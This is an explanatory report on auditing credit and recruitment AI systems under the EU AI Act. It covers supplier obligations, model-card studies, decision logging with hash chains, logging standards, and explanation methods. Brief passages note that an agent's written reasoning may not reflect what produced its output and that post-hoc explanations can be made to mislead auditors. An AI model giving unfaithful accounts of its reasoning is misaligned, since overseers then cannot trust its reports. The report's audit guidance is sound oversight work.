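If a recruitment company builds a CV-ranking tool on another developer's large language model, it may be unable to document how the training data was chosen because it doesn't know. Annex IV partly allows for this by requiring the company, as the provider, to state which pre-trained systems it used and how it integrated or modified them. The company can also test the finished tool on sample CVs and report the results by group. But if the developer replaces the model behind its online service, those results may no longer apply, and the recruitment company might not notice.

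Article 25(4) therefore requires the two companies to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the recruitment company needs to comply fully with the Act. Since the Omnibus, the paragraph expressly covers suppliers of AI models. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not those of open-source general-purpose models. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, and the Commission plans guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

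A different paragraph, Article 25(2), requires a company to share documentation, known limitations and technical access with a customer that becomes the provider, unless the company has clearly ruled out conversion into a high-risk system. Article 25(4) has no such exemption, but it doesn't list what the supplier must hand over, so what the recruitment company receives depends on negotiation. A start-up has little leverage over a large model developer, which can decline to supply the start-up at all. The Omnibus does, however, allow authorities to fine companies for breaching either paragraph.

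Providers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to document "certain information" and give it to authorities or downstream providers, the companies that build on those models, according to the Commission as quoted in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026). The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the Office sent those requests on 24 August. According to Heaton, they covered model security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Answers on these subjects would not show whether downstream providers get the documentation they need.

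### How good is documentation in practice?

Nobody can yet measure the quality of Annex IV files for credit and recruitment systems, because the duty to produce them has not begun. The closest evidence comes from model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. These cards are voluntary and few of the models are finished high-risk systems, so the figures mostly show what developers leave out when no law requires them to include it.

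Liang and colleagues (2024), the usual baseline, studied about 32,000 model cards and found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently. An auditor would most want the sections on evaluation and limitations. *MetaGAI* (2026), a later paper on generating such cards automatically, summarises the weaknesses: these two sections were often missing or incomplete, and quality varied substantially.

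Later studies report mixed results, partly because they measure different things. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers 97,940 AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories of a model's components. The inventories scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness, but coverage of the model-card fields averaged only 19.5 percent. The program that compiled the inventories may have missed information that developers wrote in ordinary prose.

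*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90 percent of 100 cards included the architecture, evaluation measures and computing requirements. However, more than 80 percent had nothing on interpretability, and several other important categories appeared in fewer than half. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards for keywords and found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them, though a keyword search can't measure the quality of that material.

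Developers seem more willing to record technical facts than to describe what could go wrong. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites an interview study in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented. The AI Act formally removes that choice, but a provider still decides which risks count as foreseeable.

The accuracy of documentation has had less attention than its completeness. The most useful study, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), inspected the cards of 500 sentiment classification models and then tested the models. About 80 percent of the cards lacked detailed information on the training process, and about 88 percent of developers had overstated their model's performance. The overstatement need not be deliberate, because a model often does worse on new data than on the data its developer chose for testing. But a bank that buys a scoring system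 still has this problem, because its applicants' data will also be new.

Researchers are now trying to use language models to draft model cards. *MetaGAI* provides a benchmark for this task, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* also addresses it. These tools could plausibly fill many of the omissions with facts from code, papers and training records, but they can't report a test that nobody ran. They might also write a fluent paragraph about a model's limitations when nobody has examined them, and an auditor would find that harder to spot than a blank field.

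### Complete files on poor systems

A provider can complete every item of Annex IV for a system that works badly. *Model Hubs and Beyond* offers some support for this concern, since some well-documented models performed well and others with similarly thorough cards did not. If the provider honestly reports the poor results, the documentation is still useful because an auditor can read them and object. It is harder to audit a system when the provider writes only that it "tested the system for bias and found the results satisfactory" and gives no evidence to check.

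Linking each claim to a test result partly solves this problem. Suppose the provider of a credit-scoring system claims that, among past borrowers who repaid, the system would have refused women at most two percentage points more often than men. The provider links this claim to a signed report that gives the model version, the data set, the date and both refusal rates. An auditor can check that the version is the one on sale, recompute the difference and, with access to the model and data, rerun the test. The auditor can also see which claims have no supporting report. Annex IV already requires the claims and the reports, but does not expressly require the provider to link them.

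The links don't help with claims the provider never made. The provider chooses the groups, the acceptable gap and the test data, and it can choose ones that make the test easy to pass. In this example, the test covers only people who received a loan, so a perfect result would reveal little about the people banks used to refuse. Auditors need their own questions, such as those in the capAI audit procedure, and the power to get answers.

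Where the Act requires a notified body to assess a biometric system, Annex VII lets the body demand further evidence or tests, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. The body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires it. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model, including its parameters. Nobody has these powers over a credit or recruitment system before release, unless the provider grants them to an auditor by contract.

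## How can a decision be traced from its inputs to its output?

To find out why a system rejected a particular applicant, an auditor needs traceability, the ability to reconstruct how an output came about. The technical documentation isn't enough, because it describes the system only in general. Traceability depends on two chains of records. The development chain shows how the model was made, from the data sources through cleaning, code and training to the approved version. The decision chain shows what happened to one applicant, from the CV the system received to the score, the threshold and the recruiter's action.

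CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, defines traceability broadly as the ability to trace a system and its history, including how developers specified, built and tested it. But for Article 12 of the AI Act, the draft uses a narrower meaning. The automatic logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The logs need not explain individual decisions, so they could show that the right version of a recruitment tool ranked CVs all week without showing how it scored any one of them.

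### How the model came to be

Suppose an employer uses a CV-scoring tool whose current model is version 3.2. An auditor who wants to know where this model came from can work backwards through four kinds of record:

- A model registry is a catalogue of trained models. It shows who approved version 3.2, when, and on the basis of which test report, and it gives the ID of the training run that produced the model.
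- An experiment tracker stores the settings and results of that run, along with the versions of the code and data that went into it.
- Version control, for which most developers use the program Git, keeps every saved state of the code, so the auditor can retrieve the code as it stood on the day of the run.
- Data lineage is a record of where each data set came from and what happened to it on the way. It leads from the cleaned training data back to the original job applications and names the script that made each change.

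The record has a gap wherever someone works outside these tools. If an engineer corrects labels in a spreadsheet and uploads the result, the new data set gets an ID, but nobody can see what changed. Auditors can look for such gaps by asking the provider to rebuild version 3.2 from the recorded code, data and settings. Training usually involves some randomness, so the rebuilt model may differ slightly, but it should give a set of test CVs nearly the same scores. A large difference means the records are incomplete or wrong. This test is realistic for a small scoring model, but far too expensive for a large language model.

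aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a practical guide, presents experiment tracking, data versioning and run IDs as ways to comply with Article 12. The article itself refers only to "the lifetime of the system" and does not say when that lifetime begins. CEN-CENELEC's draft counts events from the system's inception onwards, which would include development. Even on a narrower reading, the provider needs most of these records to write the Annex IV file.

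### How one decision was made

An applicant sends the employer a CV. The tool parses it, extracting facts such as years of experience. Version 3.2 then gives the applicant a score of 0.61. The employer's threshold is 0.65, so the tool recommends rejection. A recruiter reviews the case and rejects the applicant.

The table lists the fields a log would need for an auditor to reconstruct a decision. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code.

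| Log field | Entry | What an auditor could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Application ID | A-1047 | Which entries concern the same applicant |
| Time of each event, with time zone | Scored 09:12:04, opened 14:30:10, rejected 14:30:52 (UTC) | Whether the recruiter acted after the tool did, and how quickly |
| Hash of the CV | 9f3c… | Whether the CV on file is the one the tool read |
| Parser version and extracted features | 2.4; three years' experience, two languages | Whether an error arose in reading the CV or in scoring it |
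| Model version and hash | 3.2; 71be… | Which model to rerun |
| Score | 0.61 | Whether a rerun gives the original result |
| Threshold and date set | 0.65; 2 March | Whether the score was too low under the rule in force that day |
| Recommendation displayed | Reject | What the recruiter saw |
| Recruiter's ID, action and reason | R-12; rejected; "too little experience" | Who made the final decision, and on what stated ground |

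The auditor can now replay the decision:

1. They retrieve the CV from the archive, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the log.
2. They run the CV through parser 2.4 and check that it extracts the same features.
3. They take version 3.2 from the registry, check its hash and enter the features. The model returns 0.61.
4. They confirm that the threshold was 0.65 that day, and compare the recruiter's action with the tool's recommendation.

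The replay matches the record. But the auditor reads the CV and finds five years of experience, more than the parser extracted, because it missed a job on the second page. With the correct figure, the model returns 0.68, and the tool would not have recommended rejection. A successful replay therefore shows that the record is accurate, but not that the decision was right. The recruiter had the CV open for 42 seconds and gave "too little experience" as the reason, so they may have relied on the tool's summary, although this can't be proved from the log.

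The development chain helps explain the error. The auditor looks up the test report for parser 2.4 and finds that all the test CVs were one page long. The provider can fix the parser, and the employer can look for other applicants with longer CVs.

If the log had no parser version, the auditor would probably use the current parser, 2.5, which reads both pages, and get 0.68. They could not tell whether the original 0.61 came from an older parser, a different model or tampering with the log. Suppose instead that the log had no threshold, and the employer had raised it from 0.60 to 0.65 a week after the rejection. An auditor who saw only the current setting would wrongly conclude that the tool had followed the rule, because the applicant's 0.61 was a passing score at the time.

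### Detecting altered records

An employer that faces a discrimination claim has a motive to change its log. A hash chain makes such changes visible. For each new entry *eᵢ*, the logging program computes

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)*

where *H* is the hash function and *hᵢ₋₁* is the hash stored with the previous entry. Each hash therefore depends on all the entries before it. If someone changes a score in entry 500, the stored hash for entry 500 no longer fits, and an auditor who recomputes the chain will notice.

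A person who controls the whole log can defeat a hash chain by changing an entry and recomputing every later hash. They can also delete the most recent entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The usual remedy is to send the latest hash at regular intervals to someone outside the company, such as a time-stamping service. The auditor then checks the log against the hashes held outside. Whoever controls the log can still alter entries made since the last hash was sent. No hash chain can detect an entry that was false when the program wrote it, or an event that the program never logged.

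The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires the organisation to identify what protection its logs need against alteration. The draft lists checks for tampering as something that logging "can" include, so an auditor should not assume that a system has them.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must cover events that help identify situations where the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

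Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The article has no such list for recruitment or credit, so the provider of the CV tool has to work out which fields serve the three purposes, and it could argue that some of those in the table are unnecessary.

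Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. For credit and recruitment systems, all these duties begin on 2 December 2027.

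Six months is a short time to keep logs, given that the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. A job applicant who complains after eight months may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log, although the file on how the provider tested the tool still exists. Six months would also be too short to compare credit scores with repayments. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" support keeping logs for longer in such cases, but the company is the first to decide how long is appropriate.

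The phrase "under their control" matters when the software runs on the provider's servers. The provider then holds the score and the model version, while the recruiter's action may be stored only in the employer's personnel system. Each company can fulfil its duty and still hold only part of the decision record. To combine the records, both systems must use the same application ID and record times in a compatible way. If one uses local time without stating the zone, a rejection may appear to come before the score it relied on.

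### The two logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 are meant to fill in the detail that Article 12 leaves out. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical basis and the European one applies it to the AI Act, a division that follows a 1991 cooperation agreement between ISO and CEN. Only prEN 18229-1 is designed to become a harmonised standard for Article 12, which would give providers that follow it a legal presumption of conformity.

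Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was available as a finished European standard in October 2026. The German standards institute DIN already calls the first ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but gives no publication date and lists the European version as a final draft. prEN 18229-1 is further behind. Its public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and comment, opened on 28 May 2026, and the Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), gives 27 July as the date of the next stage. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the delayed AI Act standards available by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A catalogue now gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1, six months before the logging duties begin.

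The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 groups the triggers, the occurrences that should cause a system to write a log entry, under three headings:

- Operation includes software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- Automated monitoring includes signs of bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, and model drift, a change in how well the model performs as conditions change.
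- Human oversight covers interventions by people, such as the recruiter's rejection.

In the CV example, the score and the rejection would trigger log entries, but the parser's mistake would not, because the parser finished normally and produced a plausible number. A log that records details only when something appears to go wrong would miss such errors, so it also has to record the inputs and results of ordinary decisions.

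According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German electrotechnical association's summary of the drafts, the required information is mostly about errors. It includes the error code, severity, context and the system's response, such as retrying or alerting a user. Logs should also contain time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. An engineer could diagnose a crash from this information, but an auditor would also need the features, score and threshold to replay a rejection. ISO/IEC allows logs to contain these, and leaves the choice of which events to log largely to the provider's assessment of risk.

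The provider must explain and justify, in the technical documentation, its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of them to log. It must also specify the structure of the log data, the accuracy of the time stamps, and what happens if the log runs out of memory. An auditor can read all this before the system makes any real decisions.

Under the draft, a "governance scheme" determines who may read, write or delete log entries. According to VDE's summary, third parties may see the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. These conditions are sensible for logs that contain personal data, but a company could also use them to delay an unwelcome auditor. Access is easier to agree on before the system goes into use than after a complaint.

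CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18229-1 instead requires the provider to choose a level of traceability according to the harm that could occur. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last long enough for someone to identify the harm and establish its cause. For a recruitment tool, that could be much longer than six months if the provider regards a lost job opportunity as irreversible. The draft also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, so a case that the tool sends to a recruiter but nobody opens would qualify.

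### Decisions that are hard to replay

The replay above works because version 3.2 always gives the same features the same score. Language models often give different outputs for the same input because they generate text partly at random. Developers can reduce this variation by fixing the settings and the random seed, the number used to generate the random choices, but small differences in how servers process requests may still change the output. The log therefore has to preserve the original output as well as the information needed to reproduce it.

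The auditor can also run the same CV many times to measure how much its score varies. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The threshold is one standard deviation above the average, so the applicant would pass in about one run in six. An auditor might reasonably object to a tool that rejects people near the threshold partly by chance, even if its log is perfect.

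A bigger problem arises if the model runs on another company's servers and that company replaces it. The tool's log may contain the same model name before and after the change. If the supplier offers dated versions, the provider can request a specific one and log its full identifier. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, and then nobody outside the supplier can rerun the decision. The provider can still detect changes by sending the model the same 200 invented CVs every day. If their scores suddenly shift while the provider's own software has stayed the same, the supplier has probably changed something. The provider then has to consider whether the system still matches the one it assessed.

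AI agents make the decision chain longer. An agent that screens applicants might read a CV, query a company register, search the web and then write a recommendation. Each tool call needs its own log entry with the request, the response and the ID of the step that prompted it. If the search returned a page about someone else with the same name, the auditor can discover this only from the stored response, because the same search may give different results a month later. ISO/IEC lists communication between components and the use of external data among the sources of information to log. The agent's written reasoning may help the auditor navigate these entries, but it can't replace them, because it may not reflect what produced the output.

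To replay such a case, the auditor gives the agent the stored responses instead of letting it use its tools again. This also prevents the agent from sending the applicant a second rejection email. The replay fails if the agent takes a different step this time, because the log has no response to a request the agent didn't make in the original run. The auditor can still read what happened in the log but can't reproduce it.

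### Detailed logs and data protection

A log that allows a full replay contains a lot of personal data. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. The log also records the recruiter's activity, and an employer could use the 42 seconds to monitor how fast its staff work.

The employer can store each CV separately under stricter access rules and put only its hash and an application ID in the main log. This is better than just removing names, because a detailed career history often identifies a person anyway. The employer can later delete the CV without breaking the hash chain. It can also encrypt each applicant's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data should be deleted, which makes the data unreadable but leaves the chain intact.

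If the employer has deleted the CV but kept the extracted features, the auditor can still rerun the model and get 0.61. But they can't rerun the parser or read the second page, so they would confirm the score without finding the missing job. The provider and employer should therefore consider the time limits for complaints when they choose the deletion date. ISO/IEC requires the provider to explain and justify in the technical documentation any limits that privacy places on logging, so the auditor can object to them beforehand.

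### Testing the log before deployment

The system writes most of its log entries after release, but the provider decides before release what to log. If the provider forgets to include the parser version, the system may make thousands of decisions without logging it before anyone needs it.

An auditor can test the log with invented applicants. The provider runs a few dozen invented CVs through the complete system, with staff acting as recruiters, and separately records what happened in each case. Someone who has not seen these records then tries to reconstruct every decision using only the log and the archived files. The log has a gap wherever the reconstruction fails or differs from the provider's records. The CVs should include some that are difficult to process, such as long documents and scanned pages. In the example above, a two-page CV would have exposed the faulty parser before it affected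 any real applicant.

The test should also include failures. The auditor can fill the log's storage to see whether the tool stops or keeps making decisions without a record. They can also install a new model to check that the version number in the log changes, alter an old entry to see whether the hash check detects it, and delete one applicant's data to see what remains. If the tool spans two companies, the auditor should request the logs from both and try to match them.

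Even a thorough test will miss some logging needs. ISO/IEC concedes in the introduction to its draft that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and CEN-CENELEC includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to record. Before deployment, the auditor should therefore find out who can add a field later, how quickly they can do it, and whether the system will record the date it was added. Without that date, a later auditor could mistake blank entries from before the field existed for lost or deleted data.

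## What explanation does each audience need, and can an auditor rely on it?

A complete log can show that a lending system gave an applicant a score of −1 when the pass mark was 0, but not how the model got from the applicant's data to that score. Someone has to explain that. An auditor has to check that people get explanations they can use and that the explanations are true.

### Four audiences

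The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2019) describes an explanation as an accurate proxy for the system that people can understand. Accuracy and clarity often conflict. A list of a million parameters is accurate, but a loan applicant can't use it. Reducing the explanation to "insufficient credit history" makes it easy to read but too vague to check.

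| Audience | What they have to do | What they need to know | Relevant part of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Find and fix errors | How the model responds to each input, including unusual values | Articles 13 and 14 set requirements for what they build |
| Auditors | Judge the system against the criteria | How the provider generates explanations, and whether they match the model's behaviour | No separate right to an explanation; they rely on documentation and agreed access |
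| The deployer's staff, such as loan officers | Use, question or override a score | What the score means, what lowered it, and where the system is weak | Articles 13 and 14 |
| Affected persons | Correct an error, contest the decision or apply again | What the system contributed and what the decision rested on | Article 86 |

Auditors also have to check the explanations everyone else receives. A clear letter to an applicant is evidence of what the bank tells people, but the auditor still has to find out whether the model works as the letter describes.

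### What Articles 13, 14 and 86 require

Under Article 13, a provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must include information that helps deployers interpret the output, and must describe any technical features that help explain it. Both requirements for the instructions apply only "where applicable", and the article doesn't name any explanation method.

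Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, argues that good information about a system's capabilities and limits can generally satisfy the Act's interpretation requirement. Guidelines for each field would then set out where providers need an interpretable model or a separate explanation method. On this reading, a bank might receive a manual on what the system's scores mean in general but nothing that explains a particular applicant's score. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, with support from members that included Amazon and Microsoft.

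Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to interpret its output correctly and to disregard or reverse it (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of writing this psychological concept into the Act. Awareness is a weak requirement, since a loan officer can know about automation bias and still follow every recommendation the system makes. An auditor learns more from a trial in which staff receive some wrong scores and the provider counts how many they notice.

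Article 86 gives affected persons a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law may provide exceptions.

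The deployer owes this explanation, not the provider. A bank that buys a scoring system with no explanation function must still explain its decisions to the applicants it refuses, and it may not know what lowered their scores. It can avoid this problem by agreeing with the provider, before signing the contract, on what the system will report about each decision.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed in a case about a credit check that this includes a right to an explanation. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect. It could still matter in credit and recruitment, where a person often makes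 the final decision, because Article 86 does not require a decision to be solely automated. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do, although court rulings on credit scores have widened what counts as solely automated.

It is unclear whether people can use the right yet. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, which the Omnibus did not postpone, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. On its wording, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so a bank could argue that it doesn't have a high-risk system yet. The Act doesn't resolve this, so a court may have to.

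BEUC, the European umbrella group for consumer organisations, wants a broad reading of the right to explanation. Its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should let people recognise possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data or ineffective human oversight, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority. BEUC also wants deployers to send explanations unprompted and to give reasons for any refusal.

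Article 86 doesn't clearly guarantee that much. A bank can describe the main elements of a refusal without revealing how it validated its model. An applicant would also struggle to detect bias from a single letter, because this usually requires comparing many decisions, which auditors and authorities are better placed to do. BEUC's point is stronger for errors about the individual, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else. In a manual for companies, Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

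### A model that anyone can calculate

One way to make a model's output understandable is for the developer to use an interpretable model, which *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) defines as one that people can understand from its structure, without a separate explanation method. The other is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the output after the model has run. The same paper lists the main kinds of post-hoc explanation.

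Suppose a lender uses this interpretable model:

*score = 1 + 0.04 × income − 3 × utilisation − 0.8 × missed payments*

Income is in thousands of euros a year. Utilisation is the share of available credit that an applicant has already used. The lender approves everyone who scores 0 or above.

One applicant earns €30,000, uses 80 percent of their credit and has missed one payment. Their score is 1 + 1.2 − 2.4 − 0.8 = −1, so the lender refuses the loan.

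Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would call this model simulatable because a person can work through the whole calculation. A similar formula with 300 inputs would only be decomposable, because a person could understand each part but couldn't keep the whole in mind.

Even with three inputs, the main reason for the refusal depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. To find how much each input contributed, the lender multiplies the input's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the comparison group's average. Compared with the average applicant, who earns €40,000, income contributed 0.04 × (30 − 40) = −0.4.

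| Comparison | Its score | Income | Utilisation | Missed payments | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (40, 0.4, 0.5) | 1 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Typical approved applicant (70, 0.35, 0) | 2.75 | −1.6 | −1.35 | −0.8 | −3.75 |

Utilisation is the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but income is the main reason when the comparison is with a typical approved applicant. Both calculations are correct, and in each the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the scores.

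### Shapley values

The contributions in the table are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the participants. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP.

The calculation starts with the comparison applicant and changes one input at a time to the real applicant's value, recording how much the score moves at each step. In the lender's formula, the order of these changes makes no difference. In most complex models it does, because the effect of one input depends on the others. The Shapley value is therefore the average movement over all possible orders:

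*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set *S* of inputs that does not include input *i*. The term *v(S)* is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* change before *i* does.

Suppose the lender adds a rule that subtracts another point if utilisation is above 0.7 and the applicant has missed at least one payment. The applicant now scores −2. If we start from the average applicant and change one input at a time, the penalty appears only once both utilisation and missed payments have changed, so it counts towards whichever changes later. Each changes later in half of the possible orders, so each receives half of the penalty. The contributions become −0.4 for income, −1.7 for utilisation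 and −0.9 for missed payments.

A model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations, so programs usually take shortcuts or estimate the values from a sample. They also have to score mixtures of two people, such as one applicant's income with another's debts. Some of these mixtures may be unlike anyone in the training data, so the model's scores for them may be meaningless.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates a complex model with a simple one that is meant to hold only near a particular applicant. It works in four steps:

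1. It generates many slightly altered versions of the applicant.
2. It asks the original model to score each of them.
3. It gives more weight to the versions that most resemble the real applicant.
4. It fits a simple formula to these scores and presents the formula's weights as the explanation.

The simple formula can recover the weights 0.04, −3 and −0.8 when it is applied to the lender's original formula. Each weight is the amount the score would change if that input rose by one unit, and doesn't compare the applicant with others. An auditor shouldn't rank the inputs by the size of their weights, because one unit of income is €1,000 while one unit of utilisation is the applicant's entire credit limit.

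With the extra penalty, the result depends on how much the altered versions differ from the applicant. Suppose LIME varies only utilisation and counts all the versions equally. If utilisation ranges from 0.75 to 0.85, the weight is −3, because the penalty applies to every version. If it ranges evenly from 0.6 to 1, the weight is about −5.8, because the penalty doesn't apply to versions below 0.7. Since the versions are random, two runs with the same settings may also differ slightly.

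### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 that companies could use such explanations to inform people about automated decisions without revealing how the model works.

Under the lender's original formula, either utilisation of about 0.46 or an income of €55,000 would have secured approval if nothing else had changed. A clean payment record alone would not have been enough, because the score would still have been −0.2, but combining it with utilisation of 0.73 would have secured approval.

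Someone has to choose which of these the applicant sees. A program that searches for the smallest change needs a rule for comparing €25,000 of extra income with 34 percentage points of utilisation. It also needs a list of inputs that people can change, so that the search excludes changes such as a lower age.

An auditor can check a counterfactual without a comparison group by entering the changed values and seeing whether the model approves the loan. However, the counterfactual describes only the model. An applicant who gets a second credit card and doesn't use it will lower their utilisation while owing just as much as before. The lender may also have changed the model by the time the applicant reapplies.

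### One refusal explained four ways

The developer needs the formula, the inputs and the effect of each input across its full range. For example, every increase of ten percentage points in utilisation lowers the score by 0.3 points. The developer might then notice that the model subtracts as many points from someone who owes €400 on a €500 limit as from someone who owes €8,000 on a €10,000 limit, and test whether two such borrowers repay equally often.

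The loan officer needs a shorter explanation, for example: "The score is −1 and the pass mark is 0. Compared with the average applicant, high credit use lowered the score most. The system has no information on whether the applicant disputes the missed payment. Check the date of the credit report. You can approve this application despite the score." The officer also needs to know what −1 means in practice, for instance how many past borrowers with similar scores repaid.

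A letter to the applicant could read: "Our system scored your application below our pass mark, and a loan officer reviewed the case and refused it. The main elements were your use of 80 percent of your available credit, your income of €30,000 and one missed payment. At 46 percent credit use, with everything else the same, you would have reached the pass mark. Please tell us if any of these figures are wrong." The letter explains the system's role and gives the applicant something to correct or change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on work by Edwards and Veale, argues that an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

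The letter still doesn't justify the refusal, because a lender can correctly report that credit use lowered the score by 1.2 points without showing that credit use is a fair reason to refuse a loan. The lender would need other evidence, such as repayment data, to show that. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses financial scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate in law, and that "explanation" should be interpreted broadly.

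The auditor needs a record from which they can recompute the other explanations:

- the model version and the applicant's inputs
- the explanation method, its version and its settings, including any random seed
- the comparison group, with its values, the data they came from and the date
- the contributions and the counterfactual, with the rule that selected it

The comparison group is easy to leave out because the explanation looks complete without it. But if the record contains only "main reason: utilisation", an auditor who compares the applicant with approved applicants will find that income was the main reason and may conclude that the bank misinformed the applicant. A bank could also choose, case by case, whichever comparison gives the less awkward reason. It should therefore fix the group before the system goes into use and record it with every explanation. If the bank later updates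 the averages, it must keep the old values on file.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documents called Explanation Cards, which could help companies meet Articles 13 and 86. Such a card would be a natural place to state the comparison group.

### Do the explanations match the model?

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by their potential for legal compliance. A legal expert grouped the Act's requirements by criteria such as whom they address and what must be explained, and the paper matches these requirements with the properties of each method. The ranking may help a provider choose a method, but a suitable method can still misdescribe a particular model. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly reflects how the model reached its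 output.

The best-known early evidence that explanation methods disagree comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers then applied six explanation methods to models trained on four data sets, including one on credit, and measured whether the methods picked the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each raised or lowered the output. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners usually resolved the conflict with a rule of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

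Explanation methods can disagree and still be correct. In the loan example, two sets of Shapley values give different main reasons, and both are correct because they were calculated to answer different questions. The danger is that the reader doesn't know which question a method was used to answer.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that, for reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks. One such task is inferring whether a small change to an input would raise or lower the output. The result applies to methods whose contributions always add up to the difference from a baseline and that also satisfy a condition called linearity. It does not establish how often these methods fail. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define exactly what they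 want to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out.

Auditors can check whether the system would have approved an applicant with less debt by entering a lower debt figure. They can also test a stated reason by changing the corresponding input and checking that the score changes. Black-box access is enough for both tests.

Explanations are also poor at revealing problems that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a blurred background. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective at exposing this reliance when the user did not know what to look for. Some also falsely flagged models that did not rely on such signals. Although the study used image models, an auditor of a credit model has a similar problem, because a provider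 that knew about a misleading pattern would probably have removed it.

Post-hoc explanations can also be made to mislead on purpose, so an auditor shouldn't rely only on explanations that the provider has generated.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

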